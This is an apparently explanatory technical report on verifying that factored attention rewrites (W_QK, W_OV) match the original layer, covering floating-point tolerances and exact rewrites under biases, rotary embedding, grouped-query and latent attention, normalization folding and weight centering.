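# Checking numerically that a rewritten attention layer matches the original

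## Attention layers, their factored form and three meanings of "equal"

An attention layer is the part of a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, that moves information between positions in a text. Interpretability researchers often rewrite an attention layer in a different algebraic form to work out what a model computes from its weights. The rewritten layer is mathematically equal to the original, but its code may not be, because a program with a transposed matrix or a missing scale factor still runs without an error message. The usual safeguard is to run both versions on the same input and compare the outputs. Even when the rewrite is correct, the outputs almost never agree to the last digit because a computer rounds nearly every result, so whoever runs the check has to distinguish rounding differences from mistakes.

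### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a common practice object for interpretability because it is small and public. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, a documentation page for the model, lists a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and gives "Hello world" as tokens 15496 and 995. (With a space in front, the first of them becomes 18435: the space counts as part of the word.)

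The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. Each layer in turn computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream. Stacking the vectors as rows gives a matrix $X$ with one row per token, so for a sentence of 33 tokens, $X$ has 33 rows and 768 columns.

Each attention layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads that work in parallel, each with its own four matrices. Three of these matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, have 768 rows and 64 columns and turn a token's vector into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. The query of one token and the key of another together determine how much the first token draws on the second, and the second token's value is the content that moves to the first. The fourth matrix, $W_O$, has 64 rows and 768 columns and brings the result back to the width of the residual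 stream.

The standard form of an attention head is the sequence of steps that models run, written below in the row notation of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025).

1. Compute queries, keys and values: $Q = XW_Q$, $K = XW_K$, $V = XW_V$.
2. Compute a score for every pair of tokens: $S = QK^\top / \sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the head width. In GPT-2 small $d_h = 64$, so the scale is 8.
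3. Discard the scores for later tokens, since a token in GPT-2 can draw only on itself and on earlier ones. Then apply the softmax to each row, which means: exponentiate every remaining score and divide by the row's total. This gives the attention pattern $A$, whose rows are non-negative weights that add up to 1.
4. Mix the values with these weights: $Z = AV$.
5. Multiply by the output matrix: $O = ZW_O$. The model adds $O$ to the residual stream.

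*Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, shows these objects for a real sentence of 33 tokens. One layer's values form a 33 by 12 by 64 array, and its attention patterns are 12 grids of 33 by 33 with zeros above the diagonal.

Biases, normalization and the handling of word order complicate the picture in real models, but the algebra below is easier to follow without them.

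### Many heads as a sum

Step 5 treats each head separately, but most descriptions of attention do not. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026), an introduction for applied mathematicians, presents the usual version, which places the results $Z_1, \dots, Z_{12}$ side by side in one wide matrix and multiplies that matrix by one large output matrix. In GPT-2 small, the wide matrix has $12 \times 64 = 768$ columns, and the output matrix is 768 by 768.

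The two versions are the same computation. Cut the large output matrix into 12 horizontal blocks of 64 rows each, $W_O^{1}$ to $W_O^{12}$. Every entry of the product is a sum of 768 terms. The first 64 terms involve only head 1 and its block, the next 64 only head 2 and its block, and so on. Hence

$$\begin{pmatrix} Z_1 & \cdots & Z_{12} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} W_O^{1} \\ \vdots \\ W_O^{12} \end{pmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} Z_h W_O^{h}.$$

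*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that people often prefer the concatenated version because one large multiplication runs faster than several small ones. For theory, Elhage and colleagues prefer the sum, in which each head adds its own term to the residual stream independently of the others. An experimenter can then delete a head by deleting its term. In the TransformerLens notebook, doing this by setting one head's values to zero in GPT-2 small's first layer raises the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, from 3.999 to 5.453 on the sample sentence.

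### The factored form

The rewrite that matters most here goes one step further, inside the head. It rests on the associativity of matrix multiplication, $(BC)D = B(CD)$, and on the rule for transposing a product, $(BC)^\top = C^\top B^\top$. Apply both to the scores, leaving the scale aside for a moment:

$$QK^\top = (XW_Q)(XW_K)^\top = XW_QW_K^\top X^\top = X\,W_{QK}\,X^\top, \qquad W_{QK} = W_QW_K^\top.$$

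The output needs only associativity:

$$\big(A(XW_V)\big)W_O = AX(W_VW_O) = AX\,W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_VW_O.$$

Both forms feed the same scores into the softmax, so both have the same attention pattern $A$, and the whole head becomes

$$O = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X\,W_{QK}\,X^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) X\,W_{OV},$$

where the softmax skips later tokens as before. This is the factored form. Queries, keys and values have disappeared from it, and two merged matrices have taken the place of four. The derivation assumes nothing about $X$, so the factored form is an exact rewrite: in real-number arithmetic it equals the standard form for every input. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the head in this same notation.

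$W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ cannot be merged further into one fixed matrix, because $A$ depends on the text and the softmax is not linear.

Elhage and colleagues introduced the form because they expected the most readable version of a computation to differ from the fastest one. In $AXW_{OV}$, $A$ multiplies $X$ from the left and mixes its rows, so it determines which tokens the head takes information from. $W_{OV}$ multiplies from the right and acts on each row separately, so it determines what that information becomes. Merging matrices also removes an arbitrary choice, since doubling every entry of $W_V$ and halving every entry of $W_O$ changes all the values but leaves $W_{OV}$ the same.

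The square matrix $W_{OV}$ also allows eigenvalue analysis, which its thin factors do not, because only square matrices have eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues extended $W_{OV}$ at both ends so that it maps input tokens to output predictions, then examined the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix in a small model with one attention layer. Largely positive eigenvalues suggest that a head copies, meaning that it raises the probability of the tokens it attends to. By this measure 10 of the 12 heads copied, although Elhage and colleagues add that positive eigenvalues do not prove copying in every sense.

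Nobody runs models this way, which Elhage and colleagues call "horribly inefficient". In GPT-2 small, the two factors $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together hold 98,304 numbers, while $W_{QK}$, at 768 by 768, holds 589,824, six times as many. The score for one pair of tokens takes 64 multiplications once the queries and keys have been computed. With $W_{QK}$, it takes 768 even after the program has computed $XW_{QK}$. The extra numbers add no information, because $W_{QK}$ is a product of matrices with an inner width of 64 and so has rank at most 64.

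### Rows, columns and an ambiguous name

Elhage and colleagues write each token's vector as a column, so matrices multiply from the left and the merged matrices are $W_OW_V$ and $W_Q^\top W_K$. Here each token's vector is a row. Transposing each of the four original matrices converts between the two conventions, which leaves $W_{QK}$ unchanged but transposes $W_{OV}$. A shape check can't detect a missed transpose of $W_{OV}$, because the matrix is 768 by 768 either way.

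Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how well the directions that one component writes to match the directions that a later one reads, across seven models. Wang defines the head matrices for column vectors, but TransformerLens stores weights for row vectors, so a matrix could end up transposed during conversion. To catch this before any analysis begins, the loading code compares the converted $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ with the merged matrices from TransformerLens.

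The name "factored form" can also mislead. In this report it always means the version with $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, in which the thin factors are multiplied together. Elhage and colleagues use it in the opposite sense in their technical appendix, where they advise readers to keep low-rank matrices "in factored form" by leaving the two thin factors unmultiplied, which saves time and memory.

### One head by hand

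A head small enough for pencil and paper has two tokens, a residual stream of width 2, a head width of 1 and therefore a scale of 1. Take

$$x_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad x_2 = (0,\ 0.5), \quad W_Q = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix}1\\4\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the standard form, token 2's query is $0 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 2 = 1$. The two tokens' keys are 1 and −0.5, so token 2's scores are also 1 and −0.5. Their exponentials are 2.718 and 0.607, and dividing each by their sum gives the pattern (0.818, 0.182). The values are 1 and 2, so the weighted mix is 1.182, and multiplying it by $W_O$ gives the output (2.365, −1.182).

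For the factored form, multiply the weights first:

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 2 & -2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\\ 8 & -4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now $x_2W_{QK} = (1, -1)$. Its dot products with $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and −0.5, the same scores as before, so the attention pattern is also the same. The weighted sum of the rows $x_1W_{OV} = (2, -1)$ and $x_2W_{OV} = (4, -2)$, with weights 0.818 and 0.182, is again (2.365, −1.182). Token 1 can attend only to itself, so its output is (2, −1) in both forms.

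Suppose someone had copied $W_{OV}$ from a text that uses columns and forgotten to transpose it. Token 2's output would have been (1.544, 6.176).

### How computers round

The hand calculation quietly rounded to three decimals. Computers round too, in binary and to a fixed number of digits. Carson (2026), in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*, describes how a floating-point format divides up its bits: one holds the sign, some hold an exponent, which sets the range of sizes, and the rest hold the significand, which is the number's digits. After every addition, subtraction, multiplication or division the machine rounds the result to the nearest number that the format can hold. Carson writes this as

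$$\mathrm{fl}(x \ \mathrm{op}\ y) = (x \ \mathrm{op}\ y)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u.$$

Here $\mathrm{fl}$ marks the computed result, and $u$ is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error that one rounding can cause as long as the number is neither too large nor too small for the format. *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX* (2026) defines it as $u = 2^{-p}$, where $p$ is the number of binary digits in the significand, including a leading 1 that the format does not store. Four formats matter for attention checks:

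| Format | Bits | Digits $p$ | Unit roundoff $u$ | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp64 | 64 | 53 | $2^{-53} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ | $10^{\pm 308}$ |
| fp32 | 32 | 24 | $2^{-24} \approx 6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $10^{\pm 38}$ |
| fp16 | 16 | 11 | $2^{-11} \approx 4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | $10^{\pm 5}$ |
| bf16 | 16 | 8 | $2^{-8} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-3}$ | $10^{\pm 38}$ |

Of the two 16-bit formats, bf16 has the same range as fp32, whereas fp16 has more digits than bf16 but cannot hold anything above about 65,500 (*Mixed-precision finite element kernels and assembly*, 2024). In the hand-worked head, bf16 rounds the output 2.365 to 2.359375, because between 2 and 4 it can hold only multiples of 1/64. The next value up is 2.375.

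### Same bits, same function, same within a tolerance

"The rewritten layer equals the original" can mean three things, and people who argue about a check often have different meanings in mind.

*The same bits* means that every stored number in one result is identical to its counterpart in the other. The TransformerLens notebook computes the first layer's attention patterns twice, once in a full run of GPT-2 small and once in a run that stops after that layer, and checks that the two results match in this sense. This test is reasonable for repeated runs of the same code but too strict for comparing two different formulas. *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a manual page for the PyTorch software library, which many researchers use to run models, warns that mathematically identical computations may differ in their bits, because rounded sums and products depend on the order of the operations.

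*The same function* means that two formulas agree for every input in real-number arithmetic, without rounding. The derivation above proves that the factored form equals the standard form in this sense. It doesn't prove that a particular program implements the formulas correctly, which is the reason to run a numerical check.

*The same within a tolerance* means that two computed results differ by no more than a limit that the person running the check chooses. A numerical check normally reports this kind of equality.

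The small head's two forms are equal as functions, but rounding can make their results differ. Both calculations for token 2 can be repeated on an imaginary machine that keeps three significant decimal digits after every operation, starting from the pattern (0.818, 0.182). The standard form mixes the values first, giving 0.818 + 0.364 = 1.182, which the machine rounds to 1.18, and doubling gives 2.36. The factored form multiplies first, so 0.818 × 2 rounds to 1.64, 0.182 × 4 is 0.728, and their sum rounds to 2.37. Neither calculation contains a mistake, but the results differ in the last digit, and the true value of about 2.365 lies between them.

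If the rewrite transposes $W_{QK}$ by mistake, token 2's scores become −0.5 and −0.5, its pattern becomes (0.5, 0.5) and its output becomes (3, −1.5). A tolerance of 0.05 accepts the harmless difference between 2.36 and 2.37 and rejects the incorrect 3. A tolerance of 0.001 rejects the correct rewrite, and a tolerance of 1 accepts the transposed matrix. Checking token 1 can't reveal the mistake at any tolerance. Token 1 attends only to itself, so its weight is 1 whatever its score, and the faulty program returns (2, −1), which matches the right answer bit for bit.

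## Which rewrites are exact in real models

The head in the derivation above had four matrices, a scale, a mask and a softmax. Real models also have biases, encode word order, normalize vectors and share matrices between heads. Most of these additions still allow an exact rewrite, but often with different merged matrices, or with more than one per head. Anyone planning a check has to work this out on paper first, because a tolerance allows for rounding but can't correct a formula that lacks a term.

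Below, $X$ is the input that the head multiplies by $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. In GPT-2, $X$ is a normalized copy of the residual stream. The distinction between $X$ and the residual stream matters only if the merged matrices are meant to act on the residual stream directly.

### Biases and the constant 1

GPT-2 adds a fixed vector, a bias, to every query, key and value, so a query is $x_iW_Q + b_Q$ rather than $x_iW_Q$. Elhage and colleagues leave biases out of their equations because an extra input coordinate that always equals 1 can reproduce them. The bias becomes one more row of the weight matrix:

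$$\begin{pmatrix} x_i & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} W_Q\\ b_Q\end{pmatrix} = x_iW_Q + b_Q.$$

Doing the same for the keys gives a merged matrix with 769 rows and columns instead of 768. Before scaling, the score is then

$$x_iW_QW_K^\top x_j^\top + x_iW_Qb_K^\top + b_QW_K^\top x_j^\top + b_Qb_K^\top.$$

The second and fourth terms do not depend on $j$, the token that token $i$ attends to. They add the same amount to every score in row $i$, which multiplies every exponential in the row by the same factor, and the softmax divides that factor out. So a rewrite that omits the key bias produces wrong scores but the right attention pattern. Omitting the query bias changes the pattern because it removes the third term, which depends on $j$.

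Value biases allow a different simplification. Write $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones. The head's output is

$$A(XW_V + \mathbf{1}b_V)W_O = AXW_{OV} + (A\mathbf{1})\,b_VW_O.$$

$A\mathbf{1}$ is the column of row sums of $A$. Since each row of the pattern adds up to 1, the last term is the same vector $b_VW_O$ for every token and every text. One can therefore set all value biases to zero and move their effect into the layer's output bias:

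$$b_O' = b_O + \sum_h b_V^hW_O^h.$$

The TransformerLens reference page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* documents this step as `fold_value_biases`. The step leaves the layer's output unchanged but removes a constant from each head's own output.

Some models break the premise. They give each head a learned attention sink, a trained score $c$ that enters the softmax's denominator but belongs to no token:

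$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{c} + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Each row of attention weights now sums to less than 1, by an amount that depends on the text. In the two-token head worked by hand earlier, token 2 has scores 1 and −0.5. With $c = 0$, its weights become 0.629 and 0.140, which sum to 0.769, and token 1's only weight becomes 0.731. A value bias of 1 would contribute (1.54, −0.77) to token 2's output and (1.46, −0.73) to token 1's, whereas folding would add (2, −1) to both. The exact version keeps the term $(A\mathbf{1})\,b_VW_O$, using the actual row sums. With a sink, the key-bias terms that cancelled before no longer cancel, because they shift the scores of all tokens but not $c$.

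### Rotary position embedding

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer, so $X$ already contains the word order and the factored form needs no change. Most newer models instead use rotary position embedding, which acts between $W_Q$ and $W_K$. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. *AdaRoPE* (2026) gives the angle per position for pair $f$ as $\theta_f = b^{-2f/d_h}$, with $b$ typically 10,000. In a head of width 64, the first pair rotates by 1 radian per token and the last by about 0.00013.

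Let $R_i$ be the matrix that performs all these turns for position $i$. Turning forward by $i$ steps and back by $j$ steps amounts to turning by $i-j$ steps, so $R_iR_j^\top = R_{i-j}$ and the score before scaling is

$$(x_iW_QR_i)(x_jW_KR_j)^\top = x_i\,W_QR_{i-j}W_K^\top\,x_j^\top.$$

Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, derive the same dependence on $i-j$. The factored form still holds, but each offset $\delta$ needs its own merged matrix, $W_{QK}^{(\delta)} = W_QR_\delta W_K^\top$. The plain product $W_QW_K^\top$ is correct only at offset 0, where a token attends to itself. $W_{OV}$ is unchanged because the values are not rotated.

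Storing all these matrices is hopeless. For a head of GPT-2 small's size and a text of 1,024 tokens they would hold about 604 million numbers, nearly five times as many as the whole model has parameters. Fortunately, each turn is a combination of two fixed matrices with weights $\cos(\delta\theta_f)$ and $\sin(\delta\theta_f)$. Let $W_{Q,f}$ and $W_{K,f}$ be the two columns of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that belong to pair $f$. Then

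$$W_{QK}^{(\delta)} = \sum_f \Big[\cos(\delta\theta_f)\,W_{Q,f}W_{K,f}^\top + \sin(\delta\theta_f)\,W_{Q,f}\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}W_{K,f}^\top\Big].$$

A head of width 64 has 32 pairs, so 64 fixed matrices cover every offset.

The direction of rotation is easy to get wrong. Serret and colleagues write vectors as rows and obtain $R_{i-j}$, while *AdaRoPE* uses columns and obtains $R_{j-i}$. Using the *AdaRoPE* formula in code written for row vectors rotates every coordinate pair the wrong way. For a query (1, 0), a key (0, 1), an offset of 1 and an angle of 1 radian per token, one formula gives a score of −0.841 and the other gives +0.841. At offset 0, both give 0. The rewrite must also pair the same coordinates as the model's code, because some programs pair adjacent coordinates, while others pair each coordinate in the first half of the vector with the matching one in the second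 half.

In some models, certain pairs have $\theta_f = 0$, so they never rotate. The merged matrix then splits into a fixed part and a part that depends on the offset.

With rotation, the key bias contributes $x_iW_QR_{i-j}b_K^\top$, which varies with $j$. This term no longer cancels in the softmax, so the rewrite has to include it even when the check compares only attention patterns.

### Grouped-query attention

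In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values but keep their own queries and output matrices. Serret and colleagues describe it as "all but ubiquitous" in modern open-source models, because it reduces the number of keys and values that a model has to keep in memory. They assign head $h$ to group $g(h) = \lceil h\,N_{\text{groups}}/N_{\text{heads}}\rceil$, rounding up. The merged matrices are

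$$W_{QK}^h = W_Q^h\,(W_K^{g(h)})^\top, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_V^{g(h)}\,W_O^h.$$

These rewrites are exact under the same conditions as before. The sum that folds in the value biases runs over all heads, with $b_V^{g(h)}$ in place of $b_V^h$.

The rewrite can go wrong in assigning heads to groups. With 8 heads and 2 groups, heads 1 to 4 use the first group and heads 5 to 8 use the second. A program that alternates between the groups (1, 2, 1, 2 and so on) still produces matrices of the right shape. It also assigns heads 1, 3, 6 and 8 correctly, so checking only the first head would miss the error.

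### Normalized queries and keys, and capped scores

Some models rescale each query and key to a standard size before taking the dot product. The usual tool is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a trained gain. Write $\rho(v) = \sqrt{\lVert v\rVert^2/d + \epsilon}$ for the divisor, where $d$ is the length of the vector and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $\Gamma_Q$ and $\Gamma_K$ as diagonal matrices of gains, the score is

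$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\,W_Q\Gamma_Q\Gamma_KW_K^\top\,x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}\;\rho(x_iW_Q)\;\rho(x_jW_K)}.$$

The numerator still uses the merged matrix $W_{QK}$. The denominator depends on the lengths of the query and the key. Since $\lVert x_iW_Q\rVert^2 = x_iW_QW_Q^\top x_i^\top$, and likewise for the key, computing these lengths requires two more matrices, $W_QW_Q^\top$ and $W_KW_K^\top$. An exact rewrite still exists, but $W_{QK}$ alone no longer determines the score.

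Rescaling the coordinates of queries and keys in opposite ways preserves their dot products, but can change the scores if the model normalizes the vectors. For example, the query (1, 1) and the key (1, 0) have dot product 1. If we double the first query coordinate, halve the second, and do the reverse to the key, we get (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), whose dot product is also 1. Applying this change to all queries and keys through the weights leaves $W_QW_K^\top$ unchanged. But if the model divides each vector by its length, the score rises from 0.707 to 0.970. In a model that normalizes before applying rotary embedding, $R_{i-j}$ goes between $\Gamma_Q$ and $\Gamma_K$.

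Soft-capping, which Google's Gemma 2 models use, keeps scores between $-t$ and $t$ with a smooth curve. ML Notes' *Logit Soft-Capping* (2025) gives the formula as $\mathrm{softcap}(s) = t\tanh(s/t)$. The cap acts on finished scores, so both forms of the head remain equal as long as both apply it. With $t = 50$, a score of 1 changes by about 0.0001 and a score of 60 drops to 41.7, so a forgotten cap can go unnoticed on inputs with small scores. If a program sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before capping, the cap turns those scores into $-t$, and the tokens receive some weight. The cap also stops the key-bias terms from cancelling, because adding the same amount to every score in a row no longer shifts the capped scores equally.

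### Latent attention, where merged matrices run in production

The full factored form does unnecessary arithmetic in GPT-2, but multi-head latent attention does merge matrices when it runs. DeepSeek introduced this design in 2024 with its model DeepSeek-V2 to reduce memory use. While a model generates text, it normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and rereads them for every new one, and for long texts this rereading takes more time than the arithmetic. Latent attention instead stores one short vector $c_j$ per token, from which each head can recover its key $c_jW_{UK}$ and its value $c_jW_{UV}$.

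In practice the program never recovers them. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, set out the steps of DeepSeek's official code, which rest on the same associativity as the factored form:

1. Multiply the query by $W_{UK}^\top$, since $q_i(c_jW_{UK})^\top = (q_iW_{UK}^\top)c_j^\top$.
2. Run attention with the stored vectors $c_j$ in the role of both keys and values.
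3. Multiply the mixed result by $W_{UV}$.

Liu and colleagues use sizes from DeepSeek-V3, a successor model. With these sizes, the store holds $4.5\,d_h$ numbers per token, while twelve ordinary heads would need $24\,d_h$. However, the dot products are longer, with length $4.5\,d_h$ instead of $1.5\,d_h$.

Rotary embedding gets in the way of this merge. If DeepSeek rotated the recovered keys, $R_{i-j}$ would stand between the query-side matrix and $W_{UK}^\top$, and step 1 would need a different matrix for every offset. DeepSeek therefore splits queries and keys into two parts. One part never rotates and allows the merge. The other is short, carries the rotation, and has a key that all heads share. The score adds the two:

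$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\text{plain}}\,W_{UK}^\top c_j^\top + q_i^{\text{rot}}(k_j^{\text{rot}})^\top}{\sqrt{d_h + d_r}},$$

where $d_r$ is the width of the rotating part after its rotation. *Tucker Attention* (2026) describes the same sum as a semantic and a positional component. The scale has changed as well. In DeepSeek-V3 $d_r$ is half of $d_h$, so a rewrite that divides by $\sqrt{d_h}$ out of habit makes every score 22% too large.

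RMSNorm is also an obstacle to a merged matrix that reaches the residual stream. In the equations that Liu and colleagues give, one RMSNorm follows the matrix that produces $c_j$, and another sits at the same place on the query side. Each norm's gain can move into the next matrix, but the division by a number that differs from token to token has to remain a separate step. Serret and colleagues omit these normalizations, so a check built on their simplified equations would fail against a DeepSeek model even if the code were correct.

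The same survey covers conversion between grouped-query attention and latent attention. Without rotary embedding, algebra alone converts either one into the other exactly. With rotary embedding, no exact conversion exists, and a method named TransMLA provides an approximate one. Its first step, which is exact, mixes the key heads with length-preserving matrices and compensates in the queries. The next two steps lose precision by restricting the positional part to one head and then compressing the weights to a lower rank, so only the first step could pass an equality check.

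### Folding LayerNorm into the weights

GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to each token's vector before every attention layer:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's coordinates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation (with a small constant under the root), $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Write $\hat x = (x-\mu)/\sigma$. For any matrix $W$ with bias $b$ that follows the LayerNorm,

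$$\mathrm{LN}(x)\,W + b = \hat x\,\underbrace{\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W}_{W'} + \underbrace{\beta W + b}_{b'}.$$

LayerNorm's scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ can be folded into the weights and biases of the next linear layer, which TransformerLens does with the `fold_ln` option. The new bias is computed from the original weights $W$, not from $W'$, the weights after $\gamma$ is folded in. This step adds query, key and value biases to a model that had none, so value biases are folded afterwards.

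Because the coordinates of $\hat x$ sum to zero, subtracting the column mean from each column of $W'$ does not change the product $\hat xW'$.

For example, if $x = (3, 1)$, then $\hat x = (1, -1)$. With $\gamma = (2, 0.5)$, $\beta = (0.1, 0.3)$ and a single column $W = (1, 2)^\top$ without a bias, the original computation gives $\mathrm{LN}(x) = (2.1, -0.2)$ and an output of 1.7. Folding gives $W' = (2, 1)^\top$ and $b' = 0.7$, so the output is 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. Centering $W'$ gives $(0.5, -0.5)^\top$, and the output is still 1.7.

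Under RMSNorm, the gain folds in the same way, but centering the weights changes the output because RMSNorm does not subtract the mean. The root mean square of (3, 1) is 2.236, so the normalized vector is (1.342, 0.447). Multiplying this vector by the column $(2, 1)^\top$ gives 3.130, while multiplying it by the centered column gives 0.447. TransformerLens therefore advises users to switch off `center_weights`, and also `fold_biases`, for models with RMSNorm.

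The division by $\sigma$ always remains, since $\sigma$ depends on the vector. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a variable weight on whatever passes through the normalization. Without biases, the merged matrices can act on the mean-subtracted residual stream if each score is multiplied by $1/(\sigma_i\sigma_j)$ and each attention weight $A_{ij}$ is multiplied by $1/\sigma_j$ when it mixes the values. With biases, the constant 1 must be appended to the vector after the division, or the bias is divided by $\sigma$ too. Elhage and colleagues also note that the first layer's normalization can be applied just once, to the embedding matrix (the table of token vectors). That works for their models, which keep position out of the residual stream. In GPT-2 the position vector is added before the first LayerNorm, so $\sigma$ depends on the position as well as the token.

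### Centering the weights

The option `center_writing_weights` applies to every matrix that adds to the residual stream: the token and position embeddings, each $W_O$ and the output matrices of the other layers. With $\mathbf{1}$ now a column of $d$ ones, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream, each row loses its mean:

$$W_O' = W_O\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big).$$

The rewrite also subtracts the mean from each output bias. After this change, each token's vector in the residual stream equals the old vector minus its mean. LayerNorm would have subtracted that mean anyway, so every later layer receives the same input as before. A direct comparison of the two residual streams will fail unless it first subtracts the mean from each original vector.

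With RMSNorm, centering is not exact. Centering (3, 1) gives (1, −1), whose root mean square is 1 instead of 2.236, so RMSNorm returns a different vector. The argument also requires a LayerNorm before every layer, but OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes the outputs of its layers instead. TransformerLens' source code, reproduced in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, switches off both LayerNorm folding and centering for OLMo 2. It also skips folding for mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few of many sub-networks. Folding would still be mathematically valid there if $\gamma$ were multiplied into every matrix that follows the normalization, including the router's.

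The third centering option, `center_unembed`, changes the unembedding $W_U$, the matrix that turns the final vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The option subtracts from each row of $W_U$ its mean over the vocabulary, which shifts all logits at a given position by the same amount. The probabilities stay the same, but the size of the shift differs from position to position. A check across this transformation should compare log-probabilities, or first subtract the mean logit at each position from both sets of logits.

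That argument fails if the model soft-caps its final logits. With a cap of $t = 30$, logits of 10 and 0 become 9.65 and 0, a gap of 9.65. Lowering both by 5 before the cap gives 4.95 and −4.95, a gap of 9.91, so the probabilities change. For these models, TransformerLens prints a warning and leaves $W_U$ uncentered.

### Refactoring by singular value decomposition

Many pairs of thin matrices have the same product, and the option `refactor_factored_attn_matrices` selects a particular pair. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as $USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length 1 and $S$ is diagonal with non-negative entries. Since $W_{OV}$ has rank at most 64 in GPT-2 small, 64 columns suffice. The new factors are

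$$W_V' = US,\quad W_O' = V^\top \qquad\text{from } W_{OV} = USV^\top,$$
$$W_Q' = US^{1/2},\quad W_K' = VS^{1/2} \qquad\text{from } W_{QK} = USV^\top,$$

with a separate decomposition in each line. In the hand-worked head, $W_V = (1, 4)^\top$ and $W_O = (2, -1)$ become $(2.236, 8.944)^\top$ and $(0.894, -0.447)$. The two tokens' values change from 1 and 2 to 2.236 and 4.472, while $W_{OV}$ and the output stay the same. Because $W_O'$ preserves lengths, the mixed value now has the same length as the head's output.

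The value biases fold into the output bias as before. For queries and keys, TransformerLens appends the biases as an extra row, decomposes the enlarged matrix and splits the result again. Its documentation writes `Vh` for the matrix $V$, but PyTorch's decomposition function returns $V^\top$ under that name, so copying the formula into PyTorch introduces an unwanted transpose.

The decomposition isn't unique. Flipping the sign of a column in both $U$ and $V$ gives another valid answer, so two correct programs may return different factors, and a check should compare the products. (That queries and keys can change so freely also matters for anyone who wants to interpret them.)

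This treatment of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ is not exact in models with rotary embedding. The new factors preserve $W_QW_K^\top$, but they mix coordinates that rotate at different speeds, so in general they do not preserve $W_QR_\delta W_K^\top$. The treatment also fails when queries and keys are normalized, by the argument about lengths above. Neither rotary embedding nor normalization affects the value and output side. In grouped-query attention, each head's $W_{OV}$ has its own decomposition, so the heads in a group can no longer share one $W_V$.

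### Equivalent weights, different logits

*TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, a TransformerLens guide to turning the processing on and off, calls LayerNorm folding "mathematically equivalent". It also says that after processing the "logits will not match" those of the original Hugging Face model, and gives folding as the reason.

Both statements hold, but they concern different quantities. Besides folding, the compatibility mode by default centers the unembedding, which deliberately shifts the logits. In an fp32 comparison of raw logits, this shift is usually far larger than the rounding error. Folding alone preserves the function, but the last digits differ because the program computes and rounds $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W$ once in advance instead of multiplying by $\gamma$ at every run. The guide's remark that folding value biases leaves the "same numerics" likewise holds only up to rounding.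 Loading the model without processing gives the original logits, and switching the options off one at a time helps to locate a bug.

The rounding in advance is more serious in 16-bit formats, which may be why TransformerLens advises against processing a model at reduced precision.

Some of a model's arithmetic does not appear in its stored weights. For example, Gemma models multiply their token embeddings by $\sqrt{d}$, so a rewrite derived from the weight file alone would omit this factor. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* gives this as a case where the library must adjust the weights before any folding.

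### Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

Folding can remove every part of LayerNorm except the division by $\sigma$. Researchers often treat $\sigma$ as a constant, using the value recorded on one input. This approximation reproduces the original output on that input, but generally not on others.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) went further and fine-tuned models to work without the division by $\sigma$. They replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average in one LayerNorm at a time, fine-tuning for some steps before the next replacement. Replacing all of them at once damaged the models irreparably. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models for just as long with LayerNorm in place. The table gives the loss on held-out text from OpenWebText, the dataset they used for fine-tuning.

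| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.1006 | 3.0126 | 3.0797 |
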